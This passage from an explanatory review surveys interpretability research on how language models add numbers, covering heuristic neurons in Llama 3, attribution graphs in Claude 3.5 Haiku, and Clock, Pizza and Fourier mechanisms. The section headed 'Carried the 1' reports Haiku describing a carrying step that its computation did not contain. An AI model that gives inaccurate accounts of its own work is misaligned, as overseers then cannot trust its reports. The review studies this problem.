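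Later studies of Llama 3 models measured accuracy directly. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, picked the 320 most influential neurons for addition across layers 16 to 31 of Llama3-8B. Setting them to zero cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while setting 320 random neurons to zero left it at 92.1%. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24% by disabling only 28 neurons, all in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. They chose neurons that write to the part of the vector that carries the sum, and they interpret these neurons as Fourier features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not as heuristics. When they kept these 28 and disabled every other MLP neuron in layer 18, accuracy was still 86%.

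These experiments show that addition depends on a small number of neurons, but they don't show how those neurons produce an answer. A lookup table or a carrying routine might also use only a small part of a network.

### Reading a neuron

To see what a neuron responds to, Nikankin and colleagues recorded its activity at "=" for pairs of operands from 0 to 300 and plotted it on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A neuron that responds whenever the first number is below 50 produces a straight band. One that responds to subtractions with results from 150 to 180 produces a diagonal band, because raising both numbers by one leaves the result unchanged. A neuron sensitive to a last digit produces evenly spaced stripes. A neuron that stored the answer to one problem would produce a single dot, but none of the neuron types they describe does.

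They also checked which answers each neuron makes more likely, by multiplying its output vector $v_i$ by the fixed vector $u_t$ of every number token. For one neuron in layer 31, the ten highest-scoring numbers are 250 to 259. For a neuron used in multiplication, the top ten are all multiples of 13, including 585, 936 and 546. This neuron responds when an operand or the product is a multiple of 13.

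After looking at many such grids, Nikankin and colleagues defined five types of heuristic. The first three can apply to either operand or to the result.

| Type | The neuron responds when | Example from Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number lies in some interval | Subtractions with results from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | a number leaves a certain remainder when divided by 2 to 9, 11, 13 or 15 | Multiplications involving multiples of 13 |
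| Digit pattern | a number's digits fit a template, such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units | Subtractions whose second number ends in 8 |
| Identical operands | both numbers are the same | Subtractions such as 68−68, where the neuron favours 0 |
| Multi-result (division only) | the result is one of two to four unrelated numbers | Divisions with the result 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

A *direct* heuristic responds to a combination of both operands and raises the logits of answers that fit. An *indirect* heuristic responds to one operand, and its output vector often doesn't promote any sensible answer. For example, one neuron responds when the first number in an addition is small, but the numbers it promotes most include 922, 169 and 322. Nikankin and colleagues think indirect heuristics supply information to later neurons. They call the combination of heuristics "unordered", but this can't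 be quite right if some neurons have to act before others can use their output.

Most of the heuristics for addition seem to concern the sum. Naganna and colleagues applied the same classification to neurons that Llama-3-8B uses for addition in several wordings, and about four-fifths of the labels described a property of the sum, most often its digits.

### From 226−68 to 158

The prompt "226−68=" activates several of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe. In the first layer, the neuron for numbers above 100 responds at 226 and the neuron for numbers ending in 8 responds at 68. Attention heads copy information about 226, the minus sign and 68 to the last position. There, a neuron in layer 16 responds because the second number ends in 8. This is an indirect heuristic, and the answers its vector favours, such as 369 and 271, are unrelated to the correct answer, 158. In layer 24,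 the neuron for results from 150 to 180 responds and raises the logits of numbers in that range. The neuron for identical operands and one for multiples of 8 don't match this problem.

A neuron can respond to results from 150 to 180 before the model has the answer. It needs only a rough comparison between the sizes of the two operands, and information about both has already reached the last position. The MLP neurons in Llama 3 are well suited to such comparisons because each one takes two separate readings of the vector and multiplies them. Feucht and colleagues found that about 17 of their 28 neurons used one reading for each operand when the model answered questions such as "What month is six months after August?" For ordinary sums, both readings depended on both operands.

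The range from 150 to 180 contains 31 candidates. Other rules of the same types could single out 158. Within that range, a rule for results ending in 8 favours 158, 168 and 178, and a rule for a 5 in the tens place favours only 158 among those three. The model adds up the rules' contributions rather than eliminating candidates one after another. The range and last-digit rules therefore also promote 168, but 158 ranks higher because the tens-digit rule promotes it as well.

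### How many neurons fit a rule

An automated test determined which neurons counted as heuristics. For subtraction with operands from 0 to 300, the rule "the result is from 150 to 180" covers 4,216 of the 45,451 problems whose answer isn't negative. To see whether a neuron follows this rule, the test takes the 4,216 problems on which the neuron adds most to the correct answer's logit. If the rule covers at least 60% of them, the neuron gets the label. For indirect heuristics, the test selects the problems by the neuron's activity alone. A neuron can get several labels, and 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation got at least one.

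The 60% threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron whose activity was unrelated to the numbers would score about 9% on the rule for 150 to 180, but about 50% on "the first number is even". Each neuron also has many chances to match a rule by chance, because there are 83 possible remainder rules for each operand and another 83 for the result. Nikankin and colleagues had no independent record of what the neurons do, so they chose the threshold by manually estimating how many labels were wrong.

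People also chose the types of rule, which Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A label can be roughly right without describing what the neuron has learned. The test labels one subtraction neuron "result divisible by 8", but the ten answers this neuron promotes most, including 192, 384 and 288, are all divisible by 16. The unlabelled 9% may follow patterns that nobody recognized.

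The share of labelled neurons varies between studies. Du and colleagues used the same threshold but considered only rules about a single digit of the result, and they labelled just 66 of their 320 neurons. With the original types, Naganna and colleagues labelled 594 of 784 neurons for addition (76%), all 733 for multiplication, and 424 of 768 for division (55%). So the 91% figure depends on the list of rules as well as on the neurons. Unlabelled neurons may still carry relevant information. Du and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity of all 320 neurons together, and it identified each digit of the result with over 90% accuracy.

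### Disabling the neurons for one rule or one problem

If the labels are correct, they should predict which problems a model gets wrong when researchers disable certain neurons. Nikankin and colleagues tested this in two ways.

In one experiment, the researchers disabled every neuron labelled with a given rule, such as "the first number is even". They then compared accuracy on 100 problems where the rule applied, such as 226−68, with accuracy on 100 where it did not. For most rules, accuracy fell further on the problems where the rule applied. On those problems, it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

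If the models used a lookup table, we would not expect the lost answers to follow a rule. Too few answers were lost, also, for the neurons to perform a step that every matching problem needs. An ensemble of heuristics fits better, because other heuristics still support the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues give a second reason why so many answers survived. Some neurons don't respond to every problem their rule covers, so a neuron labelled for even first numbers may stay inactive on 226−68.

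In the other experiment, Nikankin and colleagues took one problem at a time, listed the rules that applied to its operands and correct answer, and disabled the neurons that best fitted those rules. For comparison, they disabled the same number of neurons chosen at random from heuristics that did not apply. Disabling the matching neurons reduced accuracy far more in all four models. This control is stricter than the one Du and colleagues used, because most neurons in a random sample of the whole network have little to do with arithmetic. Here both groups were important for arithmetic, and only the rules predicted which group mattered more for a given problem. This is probably the best evidence in the study that the labels describe something the model uses, even if individual labels are imprecise.

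Disabling neurons can show that a model needs them, but a damaged model might fail for many reasons. Making the model give a particular wrong answer is harder. Du and colleagues tried to change the last digit of Llama3-8B's answers to sums, for example from 136 to 137 for "120+16=". They set the 50 neurons most important for a final 6 to zero, and gave the 50 most important for a final 7 their average activity on sums that end in 7. Across all pairs of digits, this changed the last digit as intended in 81.4% of cases, and the same method worked for the tens digit in 68.1%. Success varied widely between pairs. Turning a final 0 into a 2 worked 95.2% of the time, but turning it into a 4 worked only 29.9% of the time. Even so, changing one digit at a time would be hard if the neurons stored whole answers.

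### Why some answers are wrong

Llama3-8B got 3% of additions and 16% of multiplications wrong. Nikankin and colleagues considered whether it failed on these problems because too few heuristics applied or because enough applied but supported the correct answer too weakly. They compared 50 problems that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong.

The wrong answers had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. To test the second, Nikankin and colleagues added up the heuristic neurons' contributions to the correct answer's logit, accounting for how strongly each neuron responded and how much its output vector favoured the answer. The total was slightly lower for problems the model got wrong. They concluded that weak support for the correct answer was the main cause of errors.

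This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The difference was slight, the samples were small, and the calculation left out the other candidate answers. The model could get a problem with many matching neurons wrong because those neurons also support a nearby number. Testing this would require comparing the correct answer's total with that of the answer the model gave.

### Heuristics during training

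A model might first learn arithmetic another way, such as by memorizing answers, and develop heuristics later. Nikankin and colleagues looked for signs of this in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. They examined the final copy, from step 143,000, and earlier ones at intervals of 10,000 steps, back to step 23,000.

The heuristics developed gradually during training, as more and more neurons began to follow the rules they would follow in the final model. Earlier versions of the model also contained heuristic neurons that later disappeared or changed. At each point, though, the neurons that would last until the end accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contributed to performance.

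Nikankin and colleagues then repeated the experiment on single problems with each copy. Disabling 25 matching neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero in every copy, while disabling randomly chosen heuristic neurons did much less damage. If an older mechanism had still been producing many of the correct answers, the model should have kept getting those problems right. On their project page, they conclude that a separate algorithm is unlikely to have existed during training.

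That conclusion covers only training from step 23,000 onward, because earlier copies did too poorly at arithmetic to study. An earlier mechanism could have formed and disappeared before then. Even Pythia's final copy got only 30% of additions right, and the experiments used only problems that each copy could solve. So we can't tell from Pythia whether a model that reaches 97% would replace an earlier mechanism late in training, as the small network for modular addition did.

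### When a number is one token or several

In all four models, each number in these problems was a single token. Nikankin and colleagues point out that people's arithmetic methods depend on splitting numbers into digits, and that models that receive digits separately might work differently.

Even models that represent each number as a single token seem to treat its digits partly separately. *Modular Arithmetic* describes groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B that are sensitive to the units, tens or hundreds. It tested them by swapping their activity between sums. For example, when the model ran 347+231 with the units group's activity taken from 261+512, the expected result was 573, which has the last digit of 773 and the other digits of 578. Such swaps produced the intended answer in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. These groups are far larger than the sets of 200 neurons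 per layer, and together they include an average of 60.3% of the MLP neurons in each layer.

The researchers then found familiar heuristics among the most sensitive neurons. A neuron for even results belonged to the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. They suggest that heuristics may be parts of a more orderly process that handles each digit separately. Their comparison was small and informal, and the main experiments used only sums without carries. When they swapped in units digits that should have produced a carry, the tens digit usually stayed the same, so the carry must come from elsewhere in the model.

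Gemma 2 9B, which reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, gave a different result. Just before it wrote the first digit of a three-digit answer, most neurons in its last layers were sensitive to the hundreds. A smaller group was sensitive to the tens, possibly to check for a carry, and none were sensitive to the units. Llama 3 has to produce all three digits of 578 in one forward pass, but Gemma can compute the 7 and the 8 in later passes. Disabling Llama's neurons for whole answers therefore can't show how Gemma adds.

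## Tracing one sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Nikankin and colleagues sorted thousands of neurons by the rules they implement, but left out most of the connections between them. Two papers that Anthropic published in March 2025 trace such connections for the sum 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Ameisen and colleagues explain the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to tasks that range from addition to rhyming. Haiku correctly answers all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

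### A replacement model with readable parts

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes their individual contributions hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second set of units, called *features*, to do the work of Haiku's MLP neurons. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. In slightly simplified notation, the features' estimate of what the MLP block in layer $\ell$ writes is

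$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} \sum_i a_{k,i}\, d_{k,i \to \ell}$$

where $a_{k,i}$ is how strongly feature $i$ of layer $k$ responds, and $d_{k,i \to \ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$. Training reduces the gap between this estimate and the block's real output. It also penalizes having many features active at once, because a unit that responds rarely is more likely to stand for one identifiable thing. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active at any token.

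Replacing the neurons with features gives a *replacement model*, a rough copy of the original. In a smaller 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original for about half of a varied set of texts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the copy for each prompt they study by keeping the original model's attention patterns and adding back whatever the features failed to reproduce. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output on that prompt because the researchers built it to do so, so its correct answer is no evidence that it works the way Haiku does.

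With attention fixed, the influence of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is simply

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the first feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection. Adding up all the influences on a feature gives the total that determines whether it responds. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of these influences on one prompt, from the tokens through the active features to the candidate answers. It can contain millions of connections, so a program removes the least important ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

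Because the graph describes the replacement model, it provides only hypotheses about Haiku. To test them, the researchers push the activity of a group of features in Haiku itself to the opposite of its normal value and record how later features and the answer change. Setting the activity to zero often changes too little, probably because the features capture only part of each mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues warn that some effects on later features follow automatically from the intervention method, so they treat changes in Haiku's answer as the most important check.

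### Three paths to 95

Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums and plotted each feature's activity on a grid of the two operands, as Nikankin and colleagues had done for neurons. Ameisen's team used the grids to correct some mistakes. From examples in ordinary text, they had thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", but the grid showed that it responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

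In the graph for 36+59, information about the operands travels along three paths:

- The *low-precision path* deals with rough size. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds one for "the sum is near 92".
- The *middle path* starts from features for the particular numbers and makes the estimate of the sum more precise.
- The *last-digit path* ignores size. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a feature for that pair of endings, which feeds one for "the sum ends in 5".

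Together, the estimate and the last digit then activate a feature for sums ending in 95, and Haiku answers 95. The labels on the size features are approximate, each describing a band of numbers, so "near 36" and "near 60" can lead to "near 92" instead of 96.

These features resemble the range and remainder heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3, and Ameisen and colleagues say the two results broadly agree. In their account, simple rules about the operands feed more specific rules about the sum, and they suggest calling this a "Graph of Heuristics" instead of a bag of heuristics. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

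### How a rough estimate can replace a carry

An estimate and a last digit are enough to identify the sum if the estimate is off by less than 5. For example, if the last digit is 5, the sum is the number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate, because such numbers are 10 apart.

| Estimate | Distance to 85 | Distance to 95 | Distance to 105 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 7 | 3 | 13 | 95 |
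| 99 | 14 | 4 | 6 | 95 |
| 89 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 85 |
| 101 | 16 | 6 | 4 | 105 |

More generally, if the true sum is $s$ and the estimate is $s + \delta$, the rule gives

$$\text{answer} = s + 10 \cdot \text{round}(\delta/10)$$

This equals $s$ if the estimate is off by less than 5. If it is off by more than 5 but less than 15, the answer is wrong by exactly 10. If the estimate is exactly 90, 85 and 95 are equally close.

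Neither Anthropic paper claims that Haiku rounds this way instead of adding up support for many candidates at once. But the illustration still shows roughly how precise the estimate must be to single out 95 from 85 and 105.

It also shows how a model can get the tens digit right without carrying, since an estimate of the whole sum already includes what the last digits contribute. The estimate needs more than the tens digits, because they allow any sum from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95. Placing one number in the mid-thirties and the other in the high fifties is enough to rule out 85.

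### Why the network needs partial lookup features

Ameisen and colleagues show that the kind of feature they use to study Haiku cannot, in one step, read both operands and respond whenever the two add up to a certain number.

When information about the operands first reaches the "=" position, each operand makes its own contribution to a feature's total. The feature responds if the total passes a threshold. For the sum $a+b$, write the total as $f(a,b) = p(a) + q(b)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the contributions of the first and second numbers. Then

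$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

because both sides equal $p(1) + p(2) + q(3) + q(4)$. Now suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" responds to 1+4 and to 2+3. Both totals on the left pass the threshold, so at least one total on the right must pass it too. The feature therefore also responds to 1+3, which is 4, or to 2+4, which is 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the *parallelogram constraint*, since the four sums form the corners of a parallelogram on the grid of operands.

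A feature that detects one pair of final digits avoids the problem. For example, a feature could receive 1 if the first number ends in 6 and another 1 if the second ends in 9, and activate only when the total exceeds 1.5. It would then respond to 36+59 and 16+29 but not to 36+58. Ameisen and colleagues call such units "lookup table features". In a later step, a feature for "the sum ends in 5" can combine the outputs of the features for 6+9, 7+8 and the other digit pairs whose sum ends in 5.

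These features look up only part of the answer. The rule for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 applies to 100 of the 10,000 sums and gives only their last digit. Lindsey and colleagues compare this part of Haiku's method to the single-digit addition table that many people memorize. Column addition uses the same table, but Haiku seems to get the tens digit differently, from its estimate of the sum's size.

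The constraint applies to units that compare a single total with a threshold. Llama 3's neurons are less constrained because they multiply two readings. If the vector records the sizes of the operands, one reading can be positive when their sum is above 4.5 and the other when it is below 5.5. For whole numbers, the product is then positive only when the sum is 5. Partial lookup features may therefore be less necessary in Llama than in Haiku.

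### Interfering with one path at a time

If the paths are separate in Haiku, damaging the last-digit path should change the last digit but not the rough size of the answer. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the activity of the feature group for "ends in 6". The later features on the last-digit path weakened, while the size features, including "near 92", stayed mostly intact. Haiku answered 98 with high confidence.

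The graph predicts the 9 in the tens place, because the estimate of size was still intact. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the 8 is the last digit of 9+9, as if the 9 had replaced the missing 6. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should leave 6+6 and give 92, but Haiku answered 91. They point this out and warn against reading much into such "numerology".

Both wrong answers are in the nineties, so the two results still support separate paths. They don't explain how Haiku produces a last digit when the normal path fails. Reversing a feature may also put the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, so the wrong digit may be weak evidence of how it normally adds.

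Suppressing the features for "near 30" or "near 59" weakened the estimate of the sum but did not affect the last-digit path. When the researchers reversed the lookup feature for 6+9, Haiku no longer had a reliable last digit but still had a rough estimate of the sum, so its probabilities spread over a range of 5 around the answer. Lindsey and colleagues later found the same lookup feature active outside explicit sums, for example when Haiku predicted the years in journal citations.

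### What the replacement model misses

The features reconstruct Haiku's MLP outputs with a normalized error of 21.7%, averaged over layers. The missing part appears in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no interpretation and no visible causes. A carrying step that worked mainly through this part would not appear in the diagram. The missing part might be essential to this sum or have nothing to do with it, so the 21.7% is not the probability that the explanation is wrong.

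Broader tests suggest that the graphs are more reliable for short chains of influence than for long ones. On a sample of 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between how strongly one feature influenced another in the graph and the effect of disabling the first feature in the original model. When they disturbed the 18-layer model and its replacement in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over many layers. The main route for 36+59 is fairly short, from features of the operands to lookup features, then to features of the sum and the answer.

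Another reason for caution is that the published examples are successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The addition example is probably among the better supported, because the researchers could check every feature against every two-digit sum.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organizations including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, later reviewed attempts to reproduce the method. They point out that a graph describes how a model handled one prompt, so it can show how the model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. Ameisen and colleagues had partly addressed this by studying connections that stay the same from prompt to prompt. Among the 2,931 features most active on two-digit sums in the 18-layer model, most of those connections made sense, and they formed a more general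 version of the same graph.

The review's other criticism is that training favours features that are rarely active, which can "shatter" a smooth representation into pieces. Other researchers have found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add by trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs of the same task show separate features for different combinations of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two descriptions complementary. The reviewers had a similar doubt about rhymes. Models seemed to find a word that rhymes with "bent" by combining features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether models really work this way or whether the method had split up a single rule.

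The same doubt applies to 36+59. A method that looks for rarely active parts may find many partial rules where the network has something more unified. The strongest evidence against this is that Nikankin and colleagues found similar rules in the original neurons of other models, without training a replacement. The experiments on Haiku also show that the answer's size and last digit can be wrong independently, and this result doesn't depend on exactly how the method divides each path into features.

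### "Carried the 1"

Lindsey and colleagues also told Haiku to give 36+59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. But the graph for the 95 in this conversation contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the bare sum.

Haiku's description is partly right. The model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the final 5. But the description leaves out the estimate of size and includes a carry that none of the three paths contains.

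Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how models learn. Training text contains many explanations of addition, nearly all by people who use the school method, and a model learns to explain sums by imitating them. It learns to produce the answers separately, as training adjusts its weights to make better predictions, so the explanation need not draw on the mechanism that produced the answer. A comment on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* similarly argues, about self-reports in general, that predicting what people write when they introspect teaches a model what a person would report, which is different from learning to introspect.

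Arguably, the question was ambiguous. "How did you get that?" may be a request for the steps that produced an answer or for a reason to believe it, and carrying the 1 is a good reason to believe that 36+59 is 95. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a similar distinction made by the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, who separated people's reports of information they attended to during a task from explanations that require further inference. If Haiku was justifying its answer, it gave a good justification but misdescribed how it had computed the sum. A single exchange also can't show whether Haiku would have answered a more specific question more accurately, such as whether it had estimated the size of the sum.

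*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes that for a self-report to count as true, the model's internal state must help cause the report's content. For addition, a test would be to change how a model reaches 95 and ask it again. If it still described carrying the 1, its description would not depend on the mechanism, even if the model had carried the 1 before the change.

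An experiment in *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* shows how easily a model can guess a correct explanation. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to solve several tasks without writing out their working. In one task, the model received two symbols, a table matching symbols to numbers, and another matching numbers to colours. It had to look up both numbers, subtract the smaller from the larger, and name the colour for the difference. The instructions never mentioned subtraction, and the tables changed with every example, so the model had to learn the rule from the answers. Across the tasks, the trained models generally could not give the right reasons for their answers and made up wrong ones.

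In a version that used addition instead, a model often stated the correct rule, but the researchers found that it had guessed addition about as often before any training. Addition is a natural guess for what to do with two numbers, just as carrying is the usual explanation of a sum. The comparison with Haiku is loose because these were small models with very narrow training, and the researchers suspect that the narrow training made the rules harder to explain.

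Other self-reports are more accurate. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses a study in which researchers trained models to make choices using random weights for different attributes, then asked about those weights in a separate conversation. The correlations between the weights the models reported and the ones they used were 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the same models without this training. But a model could have stored these stable preferences as facts about itself, whereas reporting how it added 36 and 59 would require access to one particular computation.

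Models may have such access to some internal states but not others. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models sometimes report their internal states accurately, but notes that they can fail to describe their calculations. Anthropic has described a set of internal representations, called the "J-space", that Claude can report when asked what it is thinking about. If Haiku's addition features lie outside any such set, its mistaken description would be unsurprising, but this is only a guess.

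Training may also improve self-reports. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) studies whether models can learn to describe their own internal mechanisms. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), faithful self-report lagged far behind task performance and then emerged sharply. Haiku's reply is therefore weak evidence about what a model trained to report its arithmetic could do.

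Haiku explained its answer after giving it, so the words "carry the 1" could misdescribe the computation without affecting the sum. When a model writes out its steps before answering, those steps can become part of the computation. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026) found that, on multi-step arithmetic problems, models had not worked out the answer by the time they finished reading the problem, and computed the intermediate results as they wrote.

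*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) looked for carries both in the written working and inside the network. It tested versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B from successive stages of training on sums of two, four and six digits. In the final version, blocking attention to written statements about carries changed the model's later predictions more than blocking attention to random statements did. Probes could also read the carries from the model's internal activity, as *Addition in Four Movements* had found in a version of Llama 3. The Haiku result therefore doesn't show that language models never represent a carry.

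But Dalton could not reliably control the answer through those internal carries. He used 64 pairs of problems in which switching a carry should have changed only one digit of the answer. Replacing the model's activity with activity from the paired problem never produced the expected answer. A method that learned which part of the activity to swap did so for one pair in the earliest version of the model and eight in the final one. The model may spread the carry over more of its activity than these interventions reached, or the probes may have found information that the model doesn't use in this form.

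## Probing how numbers are represented: circles and the Clock method

Studies of neurons and features describe addition one piece at a time, so they may miss a simpler overall pattern. Other researchers start with the vectors that represent the numbers. If a model arranges numbers in a regular shape, such as a circle, it could add two of them with one operation on that shape, such as a rotation. This idea came from studies of very small networks that performed only modular addition.

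### Grokking and the Clock method

In *modular addition*, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add this way with a cycle of 113 instead of 12. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump *grokking*.

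The change inside the network was more gradual. Nanda and colleagues worked out which periodic patterns the finished network used, then removed those patterns from earlier versions of it. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized its training pairs and did not use the patterns. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied on them more and more, although its accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only in the next stage, when the network lost the memorized answers. Training included weight decay, which constantly pushes weights to be smaller, and the general method required smaller weights than memorization did. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network did not grok. With enough training pairs, it generalized without a delay.

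The finished network used what later papers call the *Clock* method. It gives each number $a$ an angle

$$\theta_a = \frac{2\pi a}{T}$$

where the period $T$ is the number of steps in a full turn, and it represents the number by the cosine and sine of that angle. It then adds the angles of $a$ and $b$ using two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$
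$$\sin(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \sin\theta_a \cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

Finally, it gives every candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(2\pi(a+b-c)/T)$, which is highest when $c$ lies at the same angle as $a+b$. On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their total is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

With a single circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one, so the network used five. As the number runs from 0 to 112, it goes around these circles 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. On the first circle, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. But if all five circles count equally, the correct answer totals 5 and the answer that is 8 too high totals only about 1.4.

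Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits. In ablation tests of this explanation, removing any of the five frequencies made the network considerably worse, while removing any other did no harm. Removing all the others at once cut the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by 70%.

### The Pizza method and what became of the distinction

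The Clock method has to multiply information about one number by information about the other. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a network with fixed attention, which makes such multiplication difficult, did something else. It also placed the numbers on circles, but it took the midpoint between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

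$$\cos\left(\frac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right) \cdot \left(\cos\frac{\theta_a + \theta_b}{2},\ \sin\frac{\theta_a + \theta_b}{2}\right)$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the line the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues called this the *Pizza* method because the regions around these lines look like pizza slices.

The Pizza method, which uses the midpoint between the two numbers, fails when they are directly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles reduces this problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues limited the network to one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles. A network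 with ordinary attention, which they classified as using the Clock method, got 100% with three circles.

Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in design can lead networks to different algorithms for the same task. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that both methods follow one strategy, in which each circle favours a different set of candidate answers and the network picks the candidate that fits them all. They compare this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number's remainders when divided by 7 and 13 together determine its remainder when divided by 91. They also prove that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the cycle's length.

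Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then compared hundreds of trained networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. In the first layer, networks with ordinary attention formed nearly the same disc of midpoints as networks with fixed attention. So did the network that Zhong and colleagues published as an example of the Clock method. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock method is possible but does not arise naturally in such networks, although later layers can still turn the disc into a circle. The circles and the summing of scores have therefore held up better than the claim that these networks add angles in one exact step.

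The approach also extends to other tasks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains how a transformer learns modular multiplication by turning it into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$, multiplying them means adding the exponents to get $3^6$, which equals 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image-generating model also grokked modular addition using trigonometric identities.

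### Fourier features in language models

Ordinary sums don't wrap around, and language models learn them from text on all sorts of subjects, so it was not obvious that these models would use circles. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for circles in GPT-2-XL, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, and it then got 99.7% of new sums right.

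Zhou and colleagues plotted how much each layer raised the score of every possible answer. Some layers raised the scores of numbers near the correct answer, 108, and others raised the scores of numbers at regular intervals, such as the even numbers. A Fourier transform separates any such pattern into waves with different periods. A *Fourier feature* represents a number by its position on one of these waves, or equivalently on a circle. Waves with long periods indicate a number's rough size, and waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 indicate its remainders when divided by those numbers.

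To test whether the model used them, Zhou and colleagues filtered the slow waves (long periods) or the fast waves (short periods) out of its components. These are the percentages of sums it then got right:

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP blocks | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
| Fast | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

Without the slow waves in its MLP blocks, the model gave answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the right last digit. Without the fast waves in its attention layers, its answers were off by less than 6. So the size and the last digit can go wrong separately, as they did in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

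Zhou and colleagues concluded that attention layers mainly handle remainders and MLP blocks mainly handle the answer's size. This division may not hold in other models. Stolfo and colleagues had found that late MLP blocks produce the answer in GPT-J. Attention layers may also promote a last digit that earlier MLP blocks worked out.

The circles seem to come from ordinary language training. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on sums alone, starting from random weights, it reached 94.4% accuracy and showed no sign of Fourier features. Its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small reached only 54.0% when trained this way, but it reached 100% in all five training runs when they gave it the pretrained model's number vectors and kept them fixed.

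### When a periodic pattern contains usable information

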